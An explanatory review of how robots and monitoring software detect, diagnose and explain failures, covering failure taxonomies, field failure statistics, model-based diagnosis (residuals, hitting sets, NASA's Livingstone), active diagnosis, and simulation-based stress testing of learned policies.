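# How robots anticipate, detect and explain their own failures

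## What is a robot failure, and what does a robot need to know about it?

A robot fails when it does not do what its designers or users intended, or does it unsafely. Researchers have studied robot failures for decades. The online bibliography *awesome-robot-failure-management* goes back to a 1987 reading list on robot reliability, and includes a 1994 survey of fault detection and several reviews of surgical robots, whose failures can injure patients. Much of the research is on getting the robot itself, or a program that runs alongside it, to report failures, because a robot with evidence of its own failure can stop, try again or ask for help.

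In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) discuss a robot arm that has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The gripper closes short of the bowl, and the plate stays empty. Suppose somebody had knocked the camera out of place before the attempt. The displaced camera is the fault. It causes the policy, the learned or programmed rule that turns the robot's observations into actions, to misjudge the bowl's position by a few centimetres and close the gripper on air. The failure is that the bowl never reaches the plate. A bystander sees only the gripper closing too soon. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, the bystander cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or issued the closing command too early, and the two need different repairs.

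### Faults, failures and anomalies

A fault is a defect or adverse condition, inside the robot or in its surroundings, that can lead to a failure. Not every fault does. For example, a camera may shift so little that the grasp still works. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, adds an intermediate step called an error, which is a system state that can lead to a failure. In its example, poor lighting is a fault that causes an error in face recognition, which then leads to the robot's failure. The review also counts behaviour that people merely perceive as a failure. That makes sense for a robot that works among the public, but whether the robot has failed then depends partly on the observer's judgement, which the robot's sensors do not measure.

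An anomaly is an observation unlike those from normal operation, and it may be harmless. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a passing car that splashes water over a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The readings are useless for a few seconds, but if the robot can discard them and carry on, nothing has failed. The paper adds that a range of "normal" values holds only under certain assumptions, such as a flat floor, and that anomaly detectors at the time did not monitor those assumptions.

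A failure can also look normal. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants watched videos of a robot whose task was to put a water bottle in the trash can. In one video, the robot throws away a reusable thermos instead. The reach, grasp and release could all have come from a successful attempt, so a detector that looks for unusual motion would miss the failure. To catch it, a detector would have to compare the object with the request. In another video, the gripper fails to open and pushes the bottle along, and in a third, the robot moves towards the bottle and then freezes. A force sensor might detect the pushing and a simple timer might detect the freezing, but neither would detect that the robot had thrown away the wrong object.

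### What a robot can find out, and when

Evidence of a failure can arrive before a robot acts, while it acts, or afterwards. Take a robot arm that has to put a bowl on a plate. Before the arm moves, a forecast may indicate that the grasp will miss. Such a forecast can come from a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe if it takes given actions. Acting on the forecast is easy, but checking it is hard, because if the robot changes its plan, no one sees whether the original grasp would have missed. During the movement, a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot and raises an alarm when the task appears to be failing, can halt the arm before it knocks the bowl off the table. After the arm has stopped, the remaining step is to check whether the bowl is on the plate.

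People still often do that last check, although it sounds trivial. To improve a shared policy, up to 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled their attempts, and human operators labelled every attempt as a success or a failure.

What the robot finds out about a failure is separate from when it finds out. Failure detection means deciding that a failure is happening or has happened. Diagnosis means finding which component or condition is responsible. An explanation is a statement, made for a particular recipient, of why the failure occurred. These are easy to confuse now that a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can process a video of the empty plate and produce one sentence that seems to detect, diagnose and explain the failure.

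In practice, monitors often detect a problem without identifying its cause. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor, from a project on hospital transport robots, that checks whether the operating system recognises the robot's laser scanners and whether the scanners are sending messages. If the messages stop, the monitor detects a problem but doesn't identify the cause, which could be a loose cable or a crashed driver. A fault may also spread from one component to another before any monitor reacts. Mitrevski and colleagues therefore add rules that diagnose faults across the whole system by combining symptoms. For instance, initialisation errors together with a freely turning wheel point to a broken motor.

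Speed is another practical reason to keep the tasks apart. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026), a software framework for robots, runs a quick success check at intervals and calls a slower diagnosis model only when the check reports a failure with enough confidence. The robot then halts, and the model infers a cause and picks a remedy, from repeating the last movement to making a new plan. However, any failure that the quick check misses never reaches the diagnosis model.

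An explanation should also be correct, faithful and useful to its recipient. It is correct if it names the actual cause of the failure, and faithful if it reports the information and computation that produced the robot's behaviour or verdict. A language model that correctly guesses that the camera had moved, without using any information about the camera, gives a correct but unfaithful explanation. A readout of the policy's internal position estimate could be faithful and still omit that the camera had been knocked. A technician can use a measurement of the camera's displacement, while somebody at the kitchen table mostly needs to hear what to do next.

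### Sorting failures

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) gives the best-known classification of failures in field robots, based on ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles in military use and in urban search and rescue. It divides failures by source into physical and human. It sorts physical failures by subsystem: effectors (the parts that act on the world), sensors, control system, power or communications. Human failures come from either design or operation, and operating errors are either mistakes, where the person does the wrong thing, or slips, where the person attempts the right thing but does it incorrectly. For physical failures, the classification also records whether the failure ended the mission and whether a crew could repair it with the tools at hand. It is a good scheme for people who maintain robots.

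Honig and Oron-Gilad wanted a scheme for people who have to live with robots. They mainly divide failures into technical failures, in hardware or software, and interaction failures, which arise from the environment, other agents and people, and include breaches of social norms. They rate severity separately for the robot's functioning and for people's future acceptance of it. Almost all the research they surveyed dealt with technical failures, and none dealt with human errors. In *Taxonomy of trust relevant failures and mitigation strategies*, Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) later proposed a related division into design, system, expectation and user failures, and matched these with ways to repair trust.

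The number of failures a robot is said to have depends on how failure is defined. *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, by Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, counts 11,325 failures between January 2019 and October 2022 for Lindsey, a tour-guide robot in a museum in Lincoln, England. Collisions that triggered the bumper account for 3,525 of them and navigation failures for 1,631. In another 5,194 cases visitors ended the interaction early, and in 470 they walked off. A purely technical definition would exclude these last two groups, which make up half the total.

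*What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) argues that the earlier schemes give a robot too little to act on. It proposes categories that a robot's planning software could use, and describes each event by cause, condition and effect. The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a human. The effect is abortive if the mission ends, deviative if the robot's behaviour differs from what operators expected, and degradative if the system is impaired but its behaviour has not visibly changed yet.

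The condition, which is the new part, links the failure to some state of the robot or its surroundings. It specifies whether the failure came before, during or after that state, whether it was constant or intermittent, and whether the state caused it or only coincided with it. For example, if a sensor goes dead in the middle of every dive, the failure correlates with depth, which suggests flooding. But a setting that switches the sensor off after a fixed time would produce the same pattern, and changing that setting would fix the problem only if the setting was the cause.

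### The Sentry dives

This taxonomy is based on an unusually large body of evidence. Sentry is the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's autonomous underwater vehicle for deep-sea science, and after each dive its operators write a report that includes a paragraph on what happened. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 dives, totalling roughly 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to answer fixed questions about outcome, cause, condition and effect from these paragraphs. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 codings (68%), and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand.

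Nothing went wrong on 253 dives. Another 168 departed from the mission plan but reached their goals, and 24 ended in an abort. So 43% of dives had at least one failure event, but only one in eight of those dives was aborted, and 95% of all dives still achieved their main scientific objectives.

On Sentry's dive 510, for example, a methane sensor on the outside of the vehicle caused lopsided drag, and Sentry had trouble holding its course above 0.6 metres per second. Its survey lines wandered considerably, but it covered every required altitude and came back on time. A monitor that judged only the mission's success would have had nothing to report, yet the operators needed to know about the drag because they had to limit the speed on later dives. Carlson and Murphy would presumably class the event as a human design failure, a category that includes modifications after production, while Honig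 and Oron-Gilad might class it as a hardware failure. Operators could not work out the remedy from either label. They would need to know that the trouble occurred during travel above a certain speed.

Mechanical and electrical failures were the most common, but none of the four causes accounted for a majority. Thierauf and Scheutz give no percentage for any of them. Most failures were intermittent. More than one in five were constant, and these were generally associated with aborted missions.

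The 43% counts any departure from the plan, including changes that bad weather forced on the operators. GPT-4o labelled some dives as failures that Claude judged successful despite a fault, and the study counted those dives as containing a failure. It reviewed only the codings on which the two models disagreed, so a misreading that both models shared would have gone uncorrected. The causes in this dataset are whatever the operators wrote down after each dive, and the paper acknowledges that static records make causal relationships hard to establish. These limits don't affect the main finding, that failures are frequent and lost missions rare, but they are a reason not to rely on the ranking of causes.

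### How often robots fail, and why

Older figures for ground robots are much worse. Carlson and Murphy found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, though Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, notes that this range depends partly on what counts as a failure. In one of Carlson and Murphy's studies effectors caused half the failures, and in another the control system caused 54%. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, followed 15 robots over three years and found a mean of 24 hours between failures, with the robots available only 54% of the time. They warn that the intervals varied too widely for the mean to predict the next failure.

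In the 96-robot run of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. If all the robots were running, that is about 35 robot-hours per fault, fairly close to the 2004 figure. Yet the fleet lost only 1.3% of its robot time to faults. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but quick recovery evidently matters as much as infrequent faults. The fleet's software restarted failed robot workers in place while the other robots kept going.

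Some field studies count human interventions instead. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the robots navigated by themselves for more than 90% of mission time, and most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. An intervention count leaves out every failure that the operator did not notice or chose to let pass.

Many recent robots run learned policies, which can fail even when every part is working. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model that outputs robot actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* writes such a policy as $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters adjusted in training. Given the observation $o_t$ (camera images and joint positions) and the instruction $g$, the policy produces $A_t$, a short sequence of actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It yields a sequence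 of observations and actions and, at the end, an outcome of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The outcome doesn't show when or why an attempt went wrong.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLA that succeeded on 80% of single skills in simulation. A system built around the same VLA succeeded in 19 of 100 rollouts on household tasks that require the robot to perform several such skills in sequence and move around. The paper attributes 21.0% of the 81 failures to planning, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 53.1% to manipulation. *Body and Soul* (2026) also found that execution failures were the most common. Of 85 failures by a policy from Xiaomi, 50 were failures of execution, 29 were failures of decision, and six had no determinable cause. Monitors like the hospital robot's, which check whether each component is running, would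 reveal little about any of these failures.

### Measuring a monitor

To judge whether an alarm came in time, researchers need to know when the failure began, but they have no standard definition of that moment. Wang and colleagues use the earliest error from which the robot did not recover within three rounds of replanning. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks for AI coding agents, dates the failure from an irreversible event such as a fall, or from the earliest uncorrected mistake if there was no such event. Ahmed and colleagues use the last time the robot drops the object, or the time by which a fixed share of successful rollouts would have reached the stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever comes first.

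Detection time is the delay from that onset to the alarm. Defining onset as a later moment makes the same monitor look faster, so detection times from different papers are seldom comparable.

The other measures need only the outcome of each rollout. The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts on which the monitor raises an alarm. *Body and Soul* describes a possible false alarm, in which the AI model that supervised the policy told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn. False alarms interrupt the task, and Gupta and colleagues note that they also overload operators and lower their trust in the robot. Missed failures are the failed rollouts on which the monitor raises no alarm.

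Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If 90 of 100 rollouts succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. The same monitor scores 1.00 on successes and 0 on failures, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. A monitor that raises an alarm on 9 of the 90 successes and 8 of the 10 failures has a false alarm rate of 10%, misses 20% of failures and has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. More than half of its alarms are still false, because there are so few failures to detect. Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for timing, so an alarm in the last second of a rollout counts as much as one that leaves time to stop the arm.

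## How does a robot trace a fault using a model of itself?

The oldest way to find a faulty part is to give the robot a model of itself that describes how its components behave when they work properly. The robot compares the model's predictions with its sensor readings. If they disagree, some component is not behaving as described, and the structure of the model helps narrow down which one. Engineers call this model-based diagnosis. It has two branches, a numerical one from control engineering and a logic-based one from AI research.

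### Residuals

The numerical branch relies on residuals. A residual is the difference between a sensor reading $y(t)$ and the value $\hat{y}(t)$ that a physical model predicts for it:

$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t)$$

A model of a wheeled robot's motors might predict from the applied voltage that the wheels are turning fast enough to move the robot at 1.0 metre per second. If the wheel encoder, which counts rotations, gives a speed of 0.7, the residual (measured speed minus predicted speed) is −0.3. The robot reports a fault when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

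Even on a healthy robot the residual is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. Suppose healthy residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s. With a threshold of three standard deviations, 0.27% of healthy readings fall outside it. At ten readings a second, that means a false alarm about every 37 seconds. If the robot waits for three such readings in a row, false alarms drop to about one in two months of continuous running, and the wait adds only a fifth of a second. This calculation assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, which is often untrue. For instance, a motor model that ignores slopes is wrong for the whole length of a ramp.

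A single residual shows only that something is wrong. To locate the fault, engineers use several residuals that depend on different components. A broken encoder disturbs every residual that uses its readings and leaves the others near zero.

### Conflicts and hitting sets

In 1987 Raymond Reiter, and independently Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published general theories of what is now called consistency-based diagnosis. The robot starts by assuming that every component works. If the observations contradict that assumption, at least one component must be faulty.

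A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. Formally, $C$ is a conflict set if

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c \in C\}$$

is inconsistent, where $SD$ is the description of the system, $OBS$ is the observations, and $AB(c)$ means that component $c$ is abnormal. A diagnosis has to include at least one member of every conflict set, or it would leave an impossible combination in place. A set that does this is a hitting set. It is minimal if it stops being one when any member is removed. Reiter proved that the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets are exactly the minimal diagnoses.

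A robot might measure its speed with a wheel encoder, a laser scanner and visual odometry, which estimates motion from shifts in the camera image. In the model, working sensors agree. If the encoder gives 1.0 m/s but the laser and visual odometry both give 0.5 m/s, the conflict sets are {encoder, laser} and {encoder, visual}.

The sets {encoder} and {laser, visual} are both minimal diagnoses, because each hits both conflicts and no smaller subset does. The laser alone is not a diagnosis, because the encoder and visual odometry would still contradict each other. The set {encoder, laser} hits both conflicts but isn't minimal, since the encoder alone is enough.

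Both minimal diagnoses are logically possible, but the robot can rank them by probability. Suppose each sensor is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that only the encoder is faulty is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.009801. The probability that only the laser and visual odometry are faulty is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.000099. If both diagnoses fit the readings equally well, the first is 99 times as likely.

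The ratio of 99 depends on both assumptions. Two sensors that break separately would seldom give the same wrong speed, so the true ratio is probably higher. A shared cause would lower it. For example, if the laser and the camera use a common clock that runs wrong with probability 0.001, that fault could halve both measured speeds. An encoder fault would then be only about ten times as likely as the clock fault. The robot can consider the clock only if its model includes it.

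Now suppose that no sensor is broken but the floor is wet. The wheels turn fast enough to move the robot at 1.0 m/s, but they slip, and it advances at 0.5 m/s. The encoder counts the rotations correctly. The robot's model equates wheel speed with ground speed and doesn't account for slip, so the robot still diagnoses a faulty encoder, at odds of 99 to 1, and a technician replaces the working encoder.

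The model is easy to correct once somebody has thought of wheel slip. If "the wheels grip" is added as a component that can fail, the conflict sets become {encoder, grip, laser} and {encoder, grip, visual}, and {grip} joins {encoder} and {laser, visual} as a minimal diagnosis. The readings still fit both slip and a broken encoder, but if the wheels slip on this floor with probability 0.05, slip is about five times as likely.

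Adding components also makes the search harder. With 20 components there are over a million combinations of working and faulty parts, so diagnosis programs usually look for the smallest or most likely diagnoses first instead of listing them all.

### Livingstone on Deep Space One

In May 1999 NASA tested this kind of reasoning in space. A program called Remote Agent controlled Deep Space One, a probe for trying out new technologies, for parts of one week. Remote Agent had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis system called Livingstone.

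Livingstone tracked the state, or mode, of each component in its model, such as whether a switch was on, off or stuck. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that it followed the commands the executive sent to the hardware, and accepted a combination of modes only if the models for those modes were consistent with the sensor readings. This allowed it to infer the state of parts that no sensor measured directly. It then used the same models to look for a repair or a workaround. Remote Agent had little computing power, at most 45% of a 20 MHz processor, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999).

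All the hardware failures in the test were simulated, though they looked real to the software. On 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes the tests of 21 May. An electronics unit seemed to fail, and Remote Agent reactivated it. Then a sensor seemed to fail, and Remote Agent correctly identified the sensor as the problem, not the device it was measuring. In SpaceDaily's version of the JPL account, JPL's Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, compared the task to working out whether a car's warning light means a bad engine or a bad sensor. The last simulated failure was a thruster stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

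The sensor test resembles the encoder example, and Livingstone got it right. But the team had chosen the failures in advance. The original scenarios, designed in 1997 and used in testing until March 1999, already included a failed sensor, a camera switch stuck on and a thruster valve stuck closed.

One failure during the week was real. On the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine when it should have. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that the component that issued commands had stopped while other parts of the software kept running, and that the experiment team on the ground detected the problem. The bug was in Remote Agent itself, not in the spacecraft that Livingstone's models described. The team ended the planned two-day run early, with about 70% of its objectives met. A little over two days later it flew a new six-hour scenario to cover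 the rest, and Bernard and colleagues count all the objectives as achieved.

NASA later tried a successor, Livingstone 2, on the satellite Earth Observing One. The failures were again simulated, this time in the satellite's power, recorder and camera cover, according to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004). The two flights are good evidence that model-based diagnosis can run aboard a spacecraft and identify faults that its model includes. They don't measure its error rate on unplanned faults.

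### Moving in order to diagnose

On the wet floor, a broken encoder and slipping wheels could explain the same readings, but the robot can tell which is the cause by moving differently. If it drives gently, at a true speed of 0.1 m/s, an encoder that reads double will give 0.2 m/s. If slip was the problem, and gentle driving lets the wheels grip, the encoder will give 0.1 m/s. De Kleer and Williams had already proposed choosing the next measurement by how much it should reduce uncertainty. In active diagnosis, the robot chooses its movements also to reduce uncertainty.

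To compare movements, the robot needs to know how far apart the two hypotheses' predictions are for each one. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which a reading shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the true hypothesis. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, it equals $\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$. At the original speed, both hypotheses predict an encoder reading of 1.0, so the divergence is zero and more driving at that speed won't help tell them apart. For the gentle movement, $\Delta$ is 0.1. If $\sigma$ is 0.02, the divergence is 12.5, and a single reading will typically change the odds by a factor of more than 200,000. This works only if the wheels grip at low speed, which they might not on ice.

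*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to cameras and the software that processes their images. Comparing whole images would be unwieldy, so the method reduces the output to six reliability tests, which measure such things as how many visual landmarks the software finds, how sharp the image is and how many landmarks stay still between frames. It predicts the distribution of test results for each possible fault and movement by treating the fault as an intervention in a structural causal model, a set of equations describing what affects what. The robot can then compare the actual results with those it would have obtained if, say, the lens had been damaged.

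The method scores a movement $u$ for its usefulness in identifying fault $i$ as follows:

$$EI(u \mid \delta_i) = D_{KL}\big[p_i(u) \,\|\, p_0\big] + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{KL}\big[p_i(u) \,\|\, p_j(u)\big]$$

Here $p_i(u)$ is the predicted distribution of test results if fault $i$ is present, and $p_0$ is the distribution for a healthy system, averaged over the available movements. The first term is large if the fault would look different from normal operation, and the sum is large if it would look different from the other faults. The robot weights the scores by the current probability of each fault, subtracts a penalty for straying too far from its planned path, and searches for the movement with the highest total. After each movement it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

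Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with one camera. The faults included a camera that rotated about its own axis, a broken lens that turned part of the image into random pixels, and extreme lighting that hid the outer regions of the asteroid. They compared the active method with a passive version that only updates the probabilities, a set of fixed thresholds, and random movements. When the faults were severe, every method identified them within 0.4 seconds, so choosing movements had no practical benefit. When the faults were mild, only the active method succeeded. The passive version failed to detect the rotating camera, and the fixed thresholds were very sensitive to what was in the camera's view.

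This result is promising, but it comes from a small test of three faults at two levels of severity in one simulation. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time. Its fault probabilities must add up to one across the three listed faults, so if it detected a fourth kind of fault, it would attribute it to one of those three. It also needs data on each fault. Han and colleagues drew 30 samples per fault in the simulation, but on a real robot, engineers would have to stage the faults under controlled conditions. The penalty covers only departures from the planned path, not other risks of moving, such as spilling what the robot is carrying.

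### Diagnosing actions and broken rules

The components in a model can be actions as well as pieces of hardware. *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to work out which action went wrong. The robots' software has three layers. The top layer plans, the middle one breaks each planned action into steps, and the bottom one carries out skills such as navigation and gripping. Each layer has its own monitor and diagnoser, and passes any problem it cannot resolve to the layer above.

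They give the example of a robot that drops a workpiece it was supposed to insert into a machine. Its sensors are too limited to register the drop, so the skill reports success. The robot detects the problem only when the next processing step fails because the machine is empty. The top layer then looks for an alternative history that fits all the observations. It can replace an action with a faulty version, or add an outside event, such as somebody removing the piece. If a history in which the robot dropped the piece fits, the robot corrects its record of the world and plans from there. A monitor that checked only the gripper and the machine might find nothing wrong with either.

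The team has used the system in the RoboCup Logistics League, a robot competition, and reports that the robots could always attempt some recovery. The team describes the system as a proof of concept and gives no figures for how often the diagnosis was right. The layers still use mostly separate methods, which leaves uncertainty about the robots' true situation. The robots therefore recover aggressively and may give up a good position unnecessarily.

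In automated driving, part of the model can come from regulations. *Leveraging Answer Set Programming for Continuous Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Explanation* (Klampfl and Wotawa, 2024) encodes parts of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In answer set programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them all. One rule prohibits lane keeping above 60 km/h unless the car can also perform an emergency procedure called a minimum risk manoeuvre. Every 0.1 seconds, the program converts the car's speed, position and surroundings into facts and runs the solver. If the car has broken a rule, the output names the rule.

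The two researchers ran 3,908 simulated drives with four experimental lane-keeping controllers. For each controller, the program recorded between 3,804 and 222,306 violations of the rule on adapting speed to traffic. These figures are large because a violation that lasts one second counts ten times. They also include periods just after another car cut in, before the automated car had time to restore a safe distance.

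Some of the violations may not have happened. Answer set programming uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the solver cannot prove it. The controllers sent no signal when they started to brake for an obstacle, so the program assumed that they had not braked. Klampfl and Wotawa acknowledge that better feedback might remove some of the violations. The mistake is similar to the one on the wet floor, because the program treats what may be a gap in its own information as a fault in the controller. The simulation also supplied perfect knowledge of every other vehicle, which a real car lacks. Even with perfect information, identifying the broken rule shows what the car did wrong but not why the controller did it, so the method is closer to failure detection than to diagnosis.

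A real car would also have to deal with faults that spread between components. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024) propose a modular framework for automated driving that combines the results of separate monitors according to the vehicle's driving state and the dependencies between components. Because the framework accounts for these dependencies, it need not diagnose a separate fault in every program that uses data from a failed sensor.

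### The cost of writing the model

All these methods are attractive mainly because an engineer can trace the reasoning. In the speed example, the verdict on the encoder follows from two conflict sets, each of which follows from two readings and a rule. Gilpin (2020) built on this property with a system for vehicles that arranges its reasons into an argument tree. A user can follow the tree back to the evidence or ask what would have happened under other conditions. Such an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning but may still be incorrect, like the argument against the encoder on the wet floor.

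Model-based diagnosis also needs little or no failure data. Its basic form requires only a description of normal behaviour, while many learned monitors need recordings of past rollouts. This is an advantage for a new spacecraft that has never failed. The advantage shrinks in more advanced forms of the method, because ranking the diagnoses requires fault probabilities and active diagnosis requires predictions for each fault.

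However, someone has to write the model. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues say that their top layer needs an explicit model of every action fault and every outside event, and that preparing this knowledge still takes a lot of manual work. It is also easy to make small errors in the model. For example, Klampfl and Wotawa print their speeding rule in two forms, one that applies only above the speed limit and one that also applies at exactly the limit. Testing is slow too. Nayak and colleagues could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of Deep Space One's most realistic test systems.

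The usual reply is that engineers can reuse most of the work, because the reasoning program stays the same from one machine to the next and only the model changes. Bernard and colleagues add that fairly abstract models usually keep their structure when the details of a spacecraft's design change. Loigge, Mühlbacher and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can copy parts of existing models for new robots, since robots often share components. More recently, Kohl, Muck and colleagues (2025) generate the model dynamically in *Dynamic System Model Generation for Online Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues suggest that large language models could supply the common-sense knowledge that engineers now enter by hand.

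These replies address the labour better than the omissions. A model assembled from a robot's parts and connections would include the encoder and the wheels, but probably not the wet floor. Similarly, if the model of Sentry's motion predated the methane sensor on its hull, the trouble holding course that lopsided drag caused on dive 510 would look like a fault in a thruster or the steering. Some diagnosis programs include an "unknown fault" that is consistent with any reading, so that the robot can report when no listed fault fits. That wouldn't help on the wet floor, because a broken encoder would also fit the readings.

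Learned policies are harder to diagnose with a model. An engineer can describe how a wheel or a laser should behave, but nobody can write down what each part of a neural network should compute for every camera image. A robot can still use a model to rule out faults in its motors and sensors, or check the policy's behaviour against rules, as Klampfl and Wotawa do with their controllers. Both methods treat the policy as a single component that works or doesn't, so they can't identify which part of it is faulty.

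## Can failures be foreseen before the robot acts?

Engineers can run a learned policy in a simulator to find the conditions in which it fails before the robot starts work, even without a model of the policy's inner workings. Once the robot has a particular task, it can estimate its chance of success from its first observations, or use a world model to predict the outcome of its next actions.

### The cost of waiting for failures

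The simplest search draws conditions at random, runs the policy and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, an estimate from $n$ runs has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with an error of 10% takes about a million runs, about 100 of which will fail. With 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. A real robot that needs a minute per attempt would have to run nonstop for almost two years to make a million attempts.

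Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a robot arm fails in 10% of attempts in near darkness and never otherwise, and one attempt in 1,000 takes place in near darkness. The failure probability is then 1 in 10,000. If engineers simulate near darkness in half the runs, 5% of the runs fail. They have made darkness 500 times as common, so they count each failure as 1/500 of a failure, and the estimate comes back to 1 in 10,000. An error of 10% now takes about 1,900 runs. In general, the estimate is

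$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

where $p_0(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in real use and $p_\theta(x)$ is their probability in the simulation.

The engineers in this example already know that darkness is the problem. When engineers don't know which conditions are dangerous, they can search for them with the cross-entropy method. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a self-driving car on a simulated highway. The program runs a batch of simulations and selects the most dangerous, usually the 1 to 20% in which the car came closest to a collision. It then makes the conditions in those runs more likely in the next batch, and repeats. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling,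 a much smaller gain than in the darkness example.

### The most likely way to fail

Engineers can't tell from a failure rate alone what to fix, so adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that probability matters because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving policy to avoid a crash.

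The method treats the search as a game for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error. At each moment in the simulation, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another vehicle. It earns rewards for causing a failure and for choosing probable disturbances. In effect, it looks for the disturbances $x_0, \dots, x_T$ that maximise

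$$\prod_{t=0}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

among the sequences that end in failure, where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$. One version needs only control of the simulator's random number generator, so engineers can test a system without access to its inner workings.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. They reported the near-collisions to the team still developing the system. Moss, Lee and colleagues later used the method to search for inconsistencies in the paths that aircraft software predicts (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, 2020). They found more failures than the baseline methods did, and the failures they found were more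 probable. However, the most probable failure may not account for most of the risk, because many less probable ones can add up to more.

### Finding failures and repairing them

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, argue that engineers need a varied set of failures, because a policy retrained on one kind will overfit to it. Their method samples conditions $\phi$, such as the behaviour of other cars, with probability

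$$p_{\text{failure}}(\phi) \propto p_0(\phi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\theta,\phi)]_+}$$

Here $p_0(\phi)$ is how likely the conditions are, $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the cost when a policy with parameters $\theta$ runs under them, and a cost of $J^*$ or more counts as a failure. The brackets give roughly the amount by which the cost falls short of $J^*$, or zero if the cost reaches $J^*$. Conditions therefore get a high probability if they are both common and harmful.

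RADIUM keeps a set of candidate policies and a set of failures. In each round, it adjusts the policies to do better on the current failures without moving far from the original policy, then searches for new failures of the adjusted policies. Without this search, a policy could handle every failure already found and still be vulnerable to others. The search starts from ordinary conditions and gradually gives more weight to failure, so it doesn't settle on one kind of failure too early. If the simulator is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change in conditions affects the policy's performance, RADIUM uses this information to search faster.

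Dawson and colleagues tested the method on a camera-based driving policy, first in simulation and then on a one-tenth-scale race car. In 1,000 simulated trials, repair cut the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6%. In 20 trials on the real car, the rate fell from 25% (five failures) to 5% (one failure), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The same trials suggest that the simulator predicted how the car would fail better than how often. Failures found in simulation recurred on the real car, but if the original policy's true failure rate were 4.4%, 20 trials would produce five or more failures less than 0.2% of the time. In the simulated highway task, the repaired policy drove less aggressively and avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre. The task was to overtake two other cars, so whether this counts as a repair depends on how much the owner values overtaking.

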